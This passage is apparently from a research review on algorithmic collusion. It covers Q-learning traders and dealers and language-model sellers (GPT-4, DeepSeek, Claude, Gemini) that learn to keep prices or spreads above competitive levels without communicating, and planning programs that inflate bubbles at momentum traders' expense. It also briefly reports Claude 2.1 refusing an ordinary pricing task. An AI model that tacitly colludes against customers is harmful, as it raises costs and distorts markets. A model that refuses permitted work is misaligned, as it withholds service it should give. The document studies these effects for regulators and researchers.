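All the programs in the main simulations use the same method and settings. In the March 2025 version, Dou and colleagues call this similarity "instrumental, though not necessary" for collusion. They expect real trading systems to resemble one another too, because firms often build them on similar underlying models.

Dou and colleagues also tested whether traders would come to use similar learning rates on their own. Each trader received a second program that chose the learning rate of the first. A lower rate counts as more advanced in the study because it makes the estimates more accurate. A trader could raise its own profit by upgrading alone, yet the traders could still settle on less advanced programs. Dou and colleagues explain that one trader's upgrade would push the others to upgrade too, until competition had removed most of the profit.

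The traders face the same dilemma as with order sizes, but now they hold back on the quality of their software. But the program that chooses the learning rate is itself a Q-learning program, so it may fail to discover that an upgrade is profitable. A firm's staff might notice sooner. In the example, when both traders buy 35 units, either could earn about 3% more by buying 42.5 instead while the other stayed at 35. With noise at 100 units, a rough calculation from the paper's settings suggests that a firm alternating between the two order sizes could detect the difference after about 5,000 trades, which is less than three weeks of trading at one trade a minute. Learning bias may therefore last only where nobody runs such a test, or where the market changes too quickly for the test to be useful.

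### Assets that last longer than one period

Every asset in these simulations expires at the end of its period, but shares and most bonds trade for years. Dou and colleagues reply that options and futures close to expiry are among the most actively traded derivatives, and that their model describes these contracts well. Their reply doesn't cover what happens when traders can spread their orders for one asset over time.

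*Deviations from the Nash Equilibrium in a Two-Player Optimal Execution Game with Reinforcement Learning* (Lillo and Macrì, 2024) studies two programs that each have to sell a block of the same asset within a set time. Neither has private information about the asset's value. Each sale lowers the price for both, so each program gains by selling before the other. Competition therefore leads them to sell too quickly, when they would earn more in total by selling at a steadier pace. The programs used a form of deep Q-learning, and their selling schedules ended up far from the competitive benchmark and close to the best joint outcome. High profits therefore don't require assets that expire immediately. But profits alone are not enough to tell whether the programs had learned to retaliate or had failed to learn to compete.

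In the 2024 study of pseudo-collusion mentioned in the theory section, traders use simple learning programs to decide whether to pay for information and how much of their wealth to invest. Traders who take account of their effect on the price make prices less efficient than competition would when information is cheap, in line with the results of Dou and colleagues, but can make prices more efficient when it is expensive. A likely reason is that strong competition leaves too little profit to pay for research, so fewer traders do any. Dou and colleagues cannot observe this effect because their traders receive information for free.

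In the simulations of Dou and colleagues, adding traders eventually weakens collusion, but the study of pseudo-collusion finds that non-competitive pricing can persist with many traders. Having many traders may therefore not be enough to protect a market if they all learn in similar ways.

### Programs that plan ahead

Ordinary Q-learning programs learn from the results of past actions but do not predict how a series of trades might unfold. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) considers programs that pursue long-term goals by anticipating the effects of their current actions. Goldstein, who wrote the paper with Dou and Ji, calls the planning version "coupled Q-learning" and the ordinary version "reactive".

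The market in this paper also contains momentum traders, who buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen. When an asset's value goes up, the planning programs buy together until its price is above the new value, then sell, and the price falls back. Slides presented by Goldstein (2026) describe the first stage as a bubble and the second as a crash-like reversal. Programs that use reactive Q-learning do not produce this pattern.

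In an invented example, good news raises an asset's value from €100 to €112. The programs buy at an average price of €108 and push the price up to €116. Momentum traders see the rise and buy at an average of €120. As the price falls back, the programs sell at an average of €116 and earn €8 per unit. They would have earned only €4 per unit by holding the asset until its price settled at €112. The momentum traders lose €8 per unit.

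The programs have to coordinate because the first to sell gets the best price at the others' expense and may end the bubble before they can sell. Goldstein says the strategy resembles a price trigger but needs more than a trigger to sustain it. As in the earlier paper, the programs learn the strategy without communicating.

The two papers describe opposite pricing errors. Reactive programs trade too little on good news, so the price rises too little, whereas planning programs trade too much at first, so the price rises too far and then falls. Goldstein therefore regards the planning programs as a threat to market stability as well as to liquidity and informativeness.

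Goldstein described both papers as works in progress. The planning result depends heavily on the momentum traders, who lose money whenever the programs inflate a price and so have a reason to change their behaviour. If they stopped buying after price rises, the programs would have nobody to sell to at inflated prices. How long the pattern could last in a real market depends on how quickly such traders learn, or on how many new ones replace those who leave.

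Goldstein also argues that experiments with programs are more credible than experiments with people, because awareness of being in a laboratory can change how people behave but not how programs do. A program can still behave differently in a real market if prices there respond differently to orders or if its rivals use other methods. Goldstein acknowledges that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so they cannot yet check how closely the simulated markets resemble real ones.

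## Simulations of market makers: wider spreads

While informed traders collude by placing smaller orders, market makers can collude by quoting wider spreads, which makes trading more expensive for their clients.

### The price at which a dealer breaks even

In Glosten and Milgrom's 1985 model, a dealer breaks even by charging the asset's average value *given that a client chooses to buy it*.

Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) use a simple version of this market in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*. An asset is worth 0 or 4 with equal probability, or 2 on average. Each client values it at its true worth plus or minus a private amount, which reflects needs such as cash or hedging and has a standard deviation of 5. The client buys one unit if the lowest quote is no higher than this valuation. Each client is therefore partly an informed trader and partly a noise trader.

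If a dealer charges 2, about 66 in 100 clients buy when the asset is worth 4, but about 34 buy when it is worth 0. The units sold are worth 2.62 on average, so the dealer loses an average of 0.62 on each. If the dealer charges 2.68, about 60 in 100 clients buy when the asset is worth 4 and about 30 buy when it is worth 0. The units sold are worth 2.68 on average, so the dealer breaks even.

In theory, two dealers are enough to bring the price down to the break-even price of 2.68, because at any higher price either could win every client by charging slightly less. The break-even price is therefore the competitive benchmark.

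### Two dealers that learn from their profits

Colliard and colleagues had two Q-learning programs quote prices. Each chooses from 139 prices between 1.1 and 14.9, in steps of 0.1. Clients arrive one at a time, and if a client buys, the program with the lower quote makes the sale. If the quotes are equal, the programs share the sale. Each program then receives only its own profit as feedback, and a new asset replaces the old one. Each of the 1,000 runs lasts for a million clients. The results below come from the March 2025 draft. The paper appeared in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2026, according to Colliard's *AI trading algorithms can make markets less competitive*.

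The programs have no memory of past quotes or trades, so they cannot punish each other. Colliard and colleagues therefore rule out tacit collusion. Under the broader definition of Dou and colleagues, however, high profits in this market would count as learning-bias collusion.

In each of the 1,000 runs, the two programs ended on the same price as each other, and that price was above break-even. The average was 4.97. Rounding explains very little of the gap, since the highest price on the list at which neither dealer could gain by undercutting is 2.8.

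If both dealers charge 5, the model's formulas give a collusion index of about 0.86, almost the same as that of Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs, which had learned to punish each other.

The programs learned to protect against adverse selection by charging more when it was present, although nobody had told them it existed. They made a profit on average in every setting tested. A quote of 5 is 3 above the asset's average value. About 0.9 of this covers adverse selection and the other 2.1 is profit.

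### Why the programs stop undercutting

When both programs charge 5, each earns 0.30 per client on average. Either could earn 0.59 by charging 4.9, but a program observes only its profit from each client, not these averages. If it charges 4.9, it earns nothing from about seven clients in ten, who don't buy. It earns 0.9 from about two in ten, who buy an asset worth 4, and 4.9 from fewer than one in ten, who buy an asset worth 0.

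An illustrative calculation from the model's formulas shows how hard the gain is to detect. The last column gives the number of times a program would have to try each of the two prices before the expected gain reached twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance.

| Price both dealers charge | Average profit of each | Average profit from charging 0.1 less | Gain | Tries needed |
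|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.29 | about 110 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.19 | about 210 |
| 3.5 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | about 570 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.02 | about 14,000 |

The programs try each price at random only about 90 times. They also start with very high estimates for every price, which makes them try each one many more times, but mostly early on, while the rival's price is still changing. Prices fell for about the first 20,000 clients and then levelled off. At that point about one choice in five was still random, and after 100,000 clients fewer than one in 2,000 was. As prices fall, the gain from undercutting becomes harder to detect, and the programs experiment less.

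The programs learn quickly to come down to the rival's price, because the higher-priced dealer never sells anything and always earns zero. They learn only slowly to go below it, because the cheaper dealer takes the whole sale instead of half, which makes profits from undercutting vary more than profits from matching the rival's price.

Undercutting is also harder to learn when the rival is still learning. When Colliard and colleagues fixed one dealer's price at 5, the other dealer's program learned to undercut it and most often ended at 4.9. Even then, its preferred price took an average of 46,043 clients to fall to 4.9.

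The informed traders in noisy markets make a similar mistake when they avoid large orders after bad luck. However, noisy learning doesn't always raise prices. In a 2022 seminar abstract for an earlier draft, Colliard reported that a learning dealer with no competitors charged less than the monopoly price.

### Signs that dealers are learning

Colliard and colleagues then changed the market to look for patterns that would set learning dealers apart from dealers who charge the competitive price.

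| Change in the market | Competitive dealers | Learning dealers |
|---|---|---|
| No adverse selection | Spread falls to zero | Spread narrows, but profit per trade rises |
| Clients' private needs vary more | Spread narrows | Spread widens |
| More than two dealers | No effect | Spread narrows gradually |
| Asset's value becomes more volatile for a time | Spread widens | Spread widens quickly |
| Asset's value becomes less volatile for a time | Spread narrows | No change |
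| First of two clients buys | Next quote rises from 2.8 to 3.4 | Next quote rises from 4.8 to 5.8 |

**Adverse selection.** To remove only adverse selection, Colliard and colleagues made the client's decision unrelated to the asset's value but kept the probability of a sale at each price the same. Dealers then made more profit per trade, which the researchers attribute to noise. Without adverse selection, the undercutting dealer gets the large profit of 4.9 more often, so the variance of its profit is 2.93 instead of 1.81 and its average profit is harder to learn.

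This explanation is incomplete. As the paper acknowledges, undercutting also brings a larger average gain without adverse selection, which should make it easier to learn. By the same calculation as in the table of tries, a dealer would need about 80 tries to detect the gain at a price of 5 without adverse selection, compared with about 110 with it. This fits the lower quotes in the market without adverse selection, but not the finding that quotes fall by less than the dealers' costs. The pattern appeared in all nine combinations of learning rate and experimentation that the experimenters tested.

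The learning dealers charged more when clients' private needs varied more, whereas competitive dealers can charge less because a purchase is then weaker evidence of the asset's value. At prices above the asset's average value, more varied needs lead to more sales, which makes profits more variable and the gain from undercutting harder to learn.

If five dealers all charge 5, each earns only 0.12, but one that undercuts the others still earns 0.59. A dealer could detect this larger gain in about 30 tries. In the simulations, spreads kept narrowing as the number of dealers rose to ten. Researchers have found that spreads on Canadian stocks also narrowed gradually after fast market makers entered.

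After a million clients, when the programs had almost stopped experimenting, the researchers widened the gap between the asset's high and low values from 4 to 7 for the next 1,000 clients. This increased the dealers' losses from adverse selection. Within a few hundred clients, the average quote rose from 3 to almost 4 above the asset's average value. When the researchers instead narrowed the gap from 4 to 1, quotes did not change.

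The programs keep updating the estimate for the price they charge, even after they stop experimenting. With a learning rate of 0.01, results from the last 100 clients make up 63% of that estimate. Bad results soon push it below the estimate for some higher price, and the program switches. Good results only raise the estimate for the price the program already charges, so it never tries a lower price that would now earn more. Economists call this pattern "rockets and feathers" when shops pass on cost increases faster than cost cuts.

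In another version, two clients arrive one after the other before the asset's value becomes known. A purchase by the first suggests that the asset is worth more, so dealers should raise the price for the second. If the first does not buy, they should lower it. The learning dealers raised their quotes too much after a purchase and hardly lowered them when there was none. On average, the second client faced a higher price than the first, whereas competitive dealers would charge the second client less.

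The programs have less chance to learn what to charge the second client. At a first quote of 4.8, only about 30% of first clients buy. After a purchase, each program also keeps separate estimates depending on whether it made the sale, shared it or lost it to its rival, so it has less experience to base each estimate on. Colliard and colleagues suggest that spreads should widen after any rare sequence of events, and that this may help explain flash crashes, in which liquidity suddenly disappears, though they did not simulate a crash.

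None of these signs alone proves that dealers are using learning programs. For example, quotes that rise too far after a purchase should later fall part of the way back, but researchers have long seen such reversals and usually attribute them to the costs of processing orders or holding inventory. A combination of signs would be more convincing, especially if spreads responded quickly to bad shocks but not to good ones, and were wider where clients' needs varied more.

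### Tick size

Spreads widened when Colliard and colleagues reduced the tick size, the smallest step by which a quote can change, from 1 to 0.1. They should have narrowed, because a smaller tick lets a dealer undercut its rival while giving up less profit on each sale. A further reduction to 0.01 did narrow spreads, but only slightly.

With a tick of 1, a program has 13 prices to learn about and tries each about 960 times in random experiments. With a tick of 0.1, it tries each of 139 prices about 90 times, and with a tick of 0.01, it tries each of 1,399 prices about nine times. In simulations with enough experimentation to give every price about 90 tries whatever the tick, smaller ticks did narrow spreads. A regulator who reduces the tick size could therefore widen spreads if dealers don't change their programs' settings.

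Cartea, Chang and Penalva (2022), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets*, studied learning market makers that face no adverse selection and whose offers are not perfect substitutes. They found that a large tick obstructs competition, while a small one lowers trading costs but slows learning. This matches Colliard and colleagues' result when experimentation keeps pace with the number of prices, so differences in how much the programs experiment may explain much of the apparent conflict.

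Cartea, Chang and Penalva describe their dealers as tacitly colluding, but they also prove that many learning algorithms converge to equilibria of the one-period game in symmetric two-player games. Both can be true because, when the allowed prices are far apart, even a one-period equilibrium can have high prices. In the market of Colliard and colleagues, for example, if the tick is 1 and both dealers charge 4, each earns 0.21. A dealer that charged 3 would win every sale but earn only 0.12, so neither has a reason to cut its price, although 4 is well above the break-even price of 2.68.

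In such a case, the high price results from dealers competing with widely spaced prices, not from mistakes or fear of punishment, and a smaller tick would lower it. If the dealers have instead failed to learn, a smaller tick may only give them more prices to learn about.

### Why no dealer gains by experimenting more

Colliard and colleagues report that spreads are much closer to the competitive level when the programs never stop experimenting. A dealer might therefore set its program to experiment more, to undercut its rival and take all the clients.

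To test this, they let one dealer choose among three learning rates and three rates at which experimentation fades, while the other kept the original settings. Depending on how quickly experimentation faded, a dealer made between about 3,000 and 200,000 random experiments over a million clients. With the original settings, a dealer earned an average of 0.28 per client. Reducing its learning rate to a tenth cut this to 0.10. Changing the amount of experimentation raised profits slightly in some comparisons, but the difference was not statistically significant even after 1,000 runs.

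More experimentation brings little gain for two reasons. First, most experiments lose money because they use prices that the program already rates as worse. Second, the gains from successful undercutting don't last. The undercut rival stops selling, so its estimated profit at its current price falls until it tries other prices. The two dealers then share the clients at a lower price.

The rival remembers no past quotes, but it eventually responds to losing its clients. The programs don't take this into account when they choose a price, but an owner can. The paper's online appendix shows that a rational, forward-looking human dealer facing such a program does better by keeping prices high and taking most of the profit than by continuing to undercut it.

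However, the evidence that dealers would stay with the original settings is weak. A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real, and the dealers could choose only between versions of the same simple method. They could not, for example, use a program that calculates what other prices would have earned, the kind that led sellers to compete in the study by Asker and colleagues. Colliard and colleagues also found that the outcome in which both dealers experiment the most passes the same stability test, even though more experimentation leads to more competitive prices. The test therefore doesn't show which of these outcomes a market would reach.

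### Dealers who hold inventory

In an over-the-counter market, clients trade directly with dealers instead of through an exchange. *Dynamics of market making algorithms in dealer markets* (Cont and Xiong, 2023) simulates such a market with two dealers. Clients ask both dealers for a price, and each dealer quotes a bid and an ask around a market price that moves at random. A better quote raises a dealer's chance of winning the trade but doesn't guarantee it. Each dealer can hold at most five units or owe at most five, and pays a cost that grows with the square of its position.

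There is no adverse selection in this market, because a client's order doesn't help predict where the price will go next. The dealers' main risk is being left with a large inventory.

Each dealer uses deep reinforcement learning, with one neural network to choose the quotes and another to estimate how profitable they will be. The networks receive data only on the dealer's own inventory, quotes and profits. They learned from 250,000 client requests in each of 100 runs. The dealers learned to manage their inventory by lowering both quotes when they held too much of the asset, which attracts buyers and puts off sellers.

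In Cont and Xiong's simulations, the dealers quoted wider spreads than in the competitive equilibrium at every inventory level. At most levels, their quotes were even further from the market price than two colluding dealers' quotes would be, although Cont and Xiong could only approximate the collusive quotes. They call the result tacit collusion.

Punishment is an unlikely explanation for the wider spreads. A trained dealer's quotes depend only on its own inventory, so a rival's price cut can affect them only by changing which trades the dealer wins. Cont and Xiong did not test this directly by forcing one dealer to cut its price and observing how the other responded. Quotes wider than the collusive level also don't suggest a well-run cartel, which would earn more by narrowing them.

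The dealers' training may also help explain the wide spreads. Before the dealers met, Cont and Xiong trained each one to quote as a monopolist would. Spreads would stay wide if the dealers then failed to learn fully competitive quotes. Doubling the length of the training left the quotes at about the same level, so they were not still falling when training ended.

The other feature is that clients can turn down both dealers in the calculation of the competitive benchmark but not during training, when one dealer always wins the request unless its inventory limit prevents the trade. The learning dealers therefore lose less business by quoting wide spreads than they would under the benchmark's conditions. This alone would make wider spreads profitable, even for dealers that had learned to compete perfectly, and it could explain why the learning dealers' spreads were wider than the collusive level.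 Some of the apparent collusion may therefore come from comparing the dealers with a benchmark for a different market.

With three dealers instead of two, quotes were closer to the market price, but adding more dealers made little further difference. In the simulation with ten dealers, the dealers lost money for most of the training, and Cont and Xiong suspect they had not trained long enough. The results for two and three dealers agree with those of Colliard and colleagues, but the results for more than three provide little evidence of how such a market would eventually settle.

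Prices can stay informative even when spreads are wide. *The Invisible Handshake* (2025), a theoretical paper on learning agents, treats collusion in a financial market as prices that stay away from the asset's fundamental value. Dealers can quote wide spreads without colluding in this sense. If the bid falls as much as the ask rises, the midpoint doesn't change, and an outsider can still use it to judge what the asset is worth. Clients pay more to trade, so the wider spread mainly harms liquidity.

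### Could dealers learn to punish each other?

The dealers in both simulations cannot see their rivals' past quotes, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what dealers with more information would do. The informed traders in Dou and colleagues' study, for example, learned to punish each other only when they could see the previous price.

Cartea and three co-authors published another study of over-the-counter dealing in 2022. According to Cont and Xiong, its dealers use bandit algorithms, which learn the value of each option by trying it. Basic bandit algorithms don't react to a rival's last quote either, so high profits would again have to come from something other than punishment.

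A more direct test would show each dealer its rivals' recent quotes, as an open order book does, and then force one dealer to narrow its spread. Inventory would make the rivals' response harder to interpret, because a dealer may also lower its ask when it holds too much of the asset. A rival that mistook this for cheating would start a price war even though no dealer had cheated, much as firms do in Green and Porter's model.

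## Experiments with language-model agents as sellers and traders

Language-model agents can set plausible prices without the long training that Q-learning programs need. Several experiments have tested whether these agents also keep prices high in the simulated market of Calvano and colleagues, so the results are easy to compare with each other and with those for Q-learning.

### Two copies of GPT-4

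In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) replaced the two Q-learning programs in that market with two copies of GPT-4 (version 0613), an OpenAI model from 2023. They kept costs and demand the same, so the competitive price is again about 1.47 and the cartel price about 1.92.

Each run lasts 300 periods. In every period, each agent receives its unit cost, a price above which nobody would buy, an instruction to maximise long-run profit, and up to 100 periods of history covering both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits. It also receives the notes it wrote in the previous period, because the model otherwise has no memory between periods. It then writes out its reasoning, new notes and a price. Nobody tells the agents the demand formula or that the rival is a computer program, and they can communicate only through their prices.

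Fish and colleagues first checked which models could set a good price for a seller with no rival. GPT-4 found the profit-maximising price in all three runs. GPT-3.5, Claude Instant, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 Chat 13B never did, and Claude 2.1 twice refused the task because it might "manipulate prices". The check matters because a model that overcharges when alone would also overcharge beside a rival, which would look like collusion.

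The main experiment compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. Both tell the agent to put long-run profit first and to explore different strategies. The "profit text" then repeats that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. The "undercutting text" instead invites risky or aggressive experiments and adds that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

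Prices ended above the competitive level with both texts. With the undercutting text, they averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, and the reported profits imply a collusion index of 0.55. With the profit text, prices were higher, in some runs above the cartel price, and the two sellers' combined profit was close to a cartel's. If a period lasts five minutes, 300 periods take 25 hours, while the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues would take about eight years.

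### What a change of wording does

The undercutting text includes the fact that a price below the competitor's usually sells more, which the profit text omits. Asker and colleagues had shown that this kind of information about demand makes Q-learning programs compete harder, so Fish and colleagues asked agents given each text whether it was true. All 20 answers from each group were yes. Both groups therefore had the same information, and the wording changed only how they used it.

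When one agent had the profit text and the other had the undercutting text, both still charged more than the competitive price. The agent with the profit text charged more and earned less than its rival. It also charged less than it did against another agent with the profit text, so the agents adjust to the rival they face.

Another version of the instructions tested the role of patience by adding that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. In theory, this should weaken any collusion that depends on future punishment. The average price over 12 runs was 1.685, almost the same as the 1.689 without the change. But the instructions didn't specify how strongly agents should prefer earlier profit. A seller with a discount factor of 0.999 also prefers earlier profit, but it values the next period's profit almost as much as the current period's, so it would still have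 a strong incentive to collude.

### Notes about price wars

Researchers can look for the agents' reasons in the notes they write. Fish and colleagues split the agents' plans into 88,419 sentences and searched for "price war" or "pricing war". They found 239 sentences, of which 221 were about avoiding a price war. About 60% of these came from agents with the profit text, the ones that charged more.

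Fish and colleagues tested whether such notes affect prices by going back to an early period of a finished run. They replaced the agent's plan with a sentence, such as a warning against drastic price drops, erased its other notes and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by an average of 0.039, about a twelfth of the distance between the competitive and the cartel price. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038. They erased the other notes in both tests, so the erasure alone cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

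The test shows that the agents act on what is written in their notes. It is weaker evidence that worry about price wars keeps prices high in ordinary runs, where fewer than three sentences in a thousand mention one. Fish and colleagues reply that the inserted warnings had less effect on agents with the profit text, which suggests that these agents were already avoiding price wars without writing it down. But these agents may also have had less room to raise prices because they were already charging more.

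The prices themselves show some sign of reward and punishment. If a rival's price was 0.10 lower in one period, an agent with the profit text charged about 0.01 less in the next, and one with the undercutting text about 0.002 less. These responses are too small to make undercutting unprofitable. By comparison, the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues responded to a forced price cut of about 0.16 by cutting their own price by about 0.24. However, the estimates for the language-model agents average over all price movements, many of them probably tiny, and the agents might react more strongly to a large and obvious cut.

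### Patience and information

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, gave the agents an exact discount factor. They used the same two-seller market, with agents running on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model that reasons at length before it answers. "Patient" agents had a discount factor of 0.95, and "impatient" agents had a factor of 0, so only today's profit counted. A run ended when the two prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods. They ran each combination ten times, then repeated the main ones five times with GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model from OpenAI.

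The table gives their average prices. The index is a calculation from the demand formula and assumes that both sellers charge the average price.

| Pair of sellers | DeepSeek price | Index | GPT-5-mini price | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 0.91 | 2.31 | 0.14 |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 0.49 | 2.00 | 0.96 |
| One cannot see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 0.36 | 2.09 | 0.83 |
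| Both impatient | 1.47 | 0.00 | 1.05 | −1.75 |

With the DeepSeek model, patience raised prices, as theory predicts. Two patient sellers charged 22% more than the competitive price, and two impatient ones charged almost exactly the competitive price. So a numerical discount factor changed the agents' behaviour, unlike the vague preference for early profit in Fish and colleagues' experiment.

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile when sellers differ. In their theoretical model, collusion requires both sellers to be patient and able to detect each other's price cuts. Pairs of differing sellers charged less than two patient sellers with full information, but still 7% to 10% more than the competitive price.

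In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient seller charged about 1.65 and the impatient one about 1.60. The demand formula implies that the impatient seller was within about 1% of the highest profit it could have made that period, while the patient seller could have earned about 6% more by cutting its price to 1.53. In their example with unequal information, the seller that could not see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60, and the better-informed seller charged 1.55, close to its most profitable price. In both cases, one seller kept its price up and the other undercut it. This resembles a seller committed to a fixed pricing rule, with a rival taking advantage of it, more than a cartel in which each seller deters the other.

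GPT-5-mini sellers also charged less in pairs with unequal patience than in patient pairs, and Keppo and colleagues take this as support for their conclusion. But the patient pairs charged 2.31, far above the cartel price of 1.92, and lost so many customers that they would have earned little more than under competition. The unequal pairs charged close to the cartel price, so customers paid less but the sellers' profits were closer to a cartel's. Two impatient sellers charged barely more than cost, although either could have earned far more that same day at a higher price. A seller that calculated its best reply would have avoided both mistakes. The agents seem to have exaggerated whatever attitude their instructions suggested.

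GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, has a similar problem. When Fish and colleagues tested it with the profit text in February 2026, its average price was 1.79. Two sellers that both held that price would have an index of 0.89, but the reported profits give only 0.43. In many periods, the two must therefore have charged different prices or prices that were too high even for a cartel. The tendency to charge more than the competitive price persisted over two years of model development, though the newer model did not collude perfectly.

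### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also tested markets with three to five patient DeepSeek sellers. They report that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% above with four and 3% above with five, and that five sellers failed to collude.

These percentages all use the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price is lower with more sellers, so recalculating it from the demand formula changes the result.

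| Sellers | Competitive price | Cartel price | Observed price | Excess as reported | Excess recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Four sellers charged about as much above their competitive price as two did. With five, prices never settled, and the figure of 1.51 is the lowest price any seller charged in the final period, so the average was probably higher. The experiment therefore does not show that a fifth seller restores competition. The agents did take longer to settle with more sellers, averaging 542 periods with four compared with 195 with two. Prices with four or five sellers also fell much further short of what a cartel could have charged than prices with two or three.

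With three sellers, the average price equals the cartel price, which in this market is exactly $2.00. One agent quoted in the paper gave as its reasons for staying at $2.00 that its competitors charged the same and that a change would cause fluctuations. The sellers may have found the price that maximizes their joint profit, or they may have settled on a round number.

### Models from different companies

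In most of these experiments, every seller uses the same model. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, varied which companies' models ran the four sellers in a market. The models were Google's gemini-3.1-flash-lite, Anthropic's claude-haiku-4-5, OpenAI's gpt-5-nano and DeepSeek's deepseek-flash. Each was the cheapest its provider offered, and reasoning was switched off or set to the minimum. The instructions were a shortened version of the profit text. Lee ran each of 11 combinations of models 20 times, with 200 periods per run. The competitive price is 1.33 and the cartel price is 2.05.

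| Sellers | Average price | Collusion index | Runs with settled prices, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 1 |
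| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 3 |
| Two DeepSeek, two GPT | 1.55 | −0.11 | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

The first four rows contain three different outcomes that a high average price would not distinguish.

Claude sellers came closest to successful collusion. They usually agreed on a price between 1.75 and 2.25 within 15 periods and then kept it.

Every Gemini seller in the study opened at exactly 3.00, and in 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs the sellers made the shared error of settling on that price. At 3.00 so few customers buy that each seller earns less than half its competitive profit, yet the agents described the situation in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Customers were also worse off than under a cartel.

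GPT sellers failed to coordinate. Each moved its price a little towards its rivals' prices in every period, so prices across the market drifted, usually to around 3.00 and twice to below cost. Anyone who looked only at profits would take the index of −0.15 as a sign of fierce competition.

Even the Claude and Gemini markets show little sign of punishment. After the first 30 periods, Gemini sellers lowered their price in the period after a rival undercut them only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers did so 18% of the time. Lee calculates that a seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the other three stayed at the cartel price would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. If the others rarely retaliate, the price stays high because nobody tries such a cut. This is closer to learning-bias collusion than to collusion sustained by punishment, although these agents have no table of mistaken estimates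 and just stop experimenting. However, Lee counted every undercut of a cent or more and did not force a large one, which might have provoked a stronger response.

Differences in concern about price wars also do not seem to explain why some models charge more than others. DeepSeek agents mentioned price wars in 53% of their notes and Claude agents in 4%, but Claude sellers charged much more. Fish and colleagues did find, however, that a warning about price wars can raise prices within one model.

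### Does mixing models prevent collusion?

Mixing models made no clear difference to collusion on average in Lee's experiment. The collusion index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets. Markets with Gemini tended to be more collusive than their members' single-model markets, because Gemini started with a high price and stopped cutting it early. Markets with Claude but not Gemini tended to be less collusive. The market with one seller of each model had an index near zero, and Lee describes it as significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. But that result depends on the statistical test. On the test that Lee names as primary, none of the seven mixed markets differs clearly from its single-model counterparts after a correction for seven comparisons.

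GPT sellers had a much clearer effect on price stability. Prices settled in 102 of 120 runs without GPT sellers and in only 11 of 100 with them. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep the prices of two otherwise stable Gemini sellers moving.

Lee also examined which seller gains when models differ. In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged an average of 1.85 and DeepSeek 1.79. That small difference moved enough customers to give DeepSeek an index of 0.87 and Gemini only 0.59. In the markets with two models, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and Gemini more than GPT. Lee writes that the same order appears when all four compete, but Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek in that market. Still, the seller whose high price keeps the market's prices up usually doesn't profit most.

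Keppo and colleagues saw something similar when they paired their 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a 14-billion-parameter one. Prices were almost as high as with two large models, but took more than twice as long to settle. They call the larger model the leader because it held its price steady early on. By the end, though, it was charging less than the smaller model, about 1.75 compared with about 1.80.

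In other experiments, firms choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. Lee reports that Lin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents run two firms that could each make two products, with each firm having lower costs for one of them. Without exchanging messages, each firm withdrew from the product that its rival made more cheaply. Some specialisation is efficient in such a market, but complete specialisation leaves each product with only one supplier. *Institutional AI* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Lee reports that pairs of different models divided the market about as much as pairs of the same model.

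The brand of the model alone therefore offers little protection against collusion. The particular model's behavior, the goal its owner gave it and the information it could see mattered more. A different type of program can also disrupt coordination. When Keppo and colleagues paired a DeepSeek seller with a Q-learning program that they had trained against another Q-learning program, prices did not settle within 1,000 periods. At the end, the lower of the two prices was 2% above the competitive level if the Q-learning program had stopped learning, and 8% above it if the program was still learning. The disruption may be due more to the unfamiliar partner than to the language model, because the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues also lost most of their collusive profit when they were first paired with an unfamiliar partner.

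### How the agent connects to the market

Calling a large language model to set every price is expensive, so a firm might call one only occasionally. Bichler and colleagues compared different ways of doing this in their market for identical goods, where most ordinary learning programs end up competing.

One agent, which followed the design of Fish and colleagues, read the full list of recent prices, including its rival's, and set one price each period. Two such agents kept prices high, even though their goods were identical and a slightly lower price would win every customer. Another agent read only a summary of past results. Every 25 periods it assigned a probability to each possible price, and a simple program used those probabilities to draw prices at random until the next update. When two of these agents competed, their prices moved towards the competitive price.

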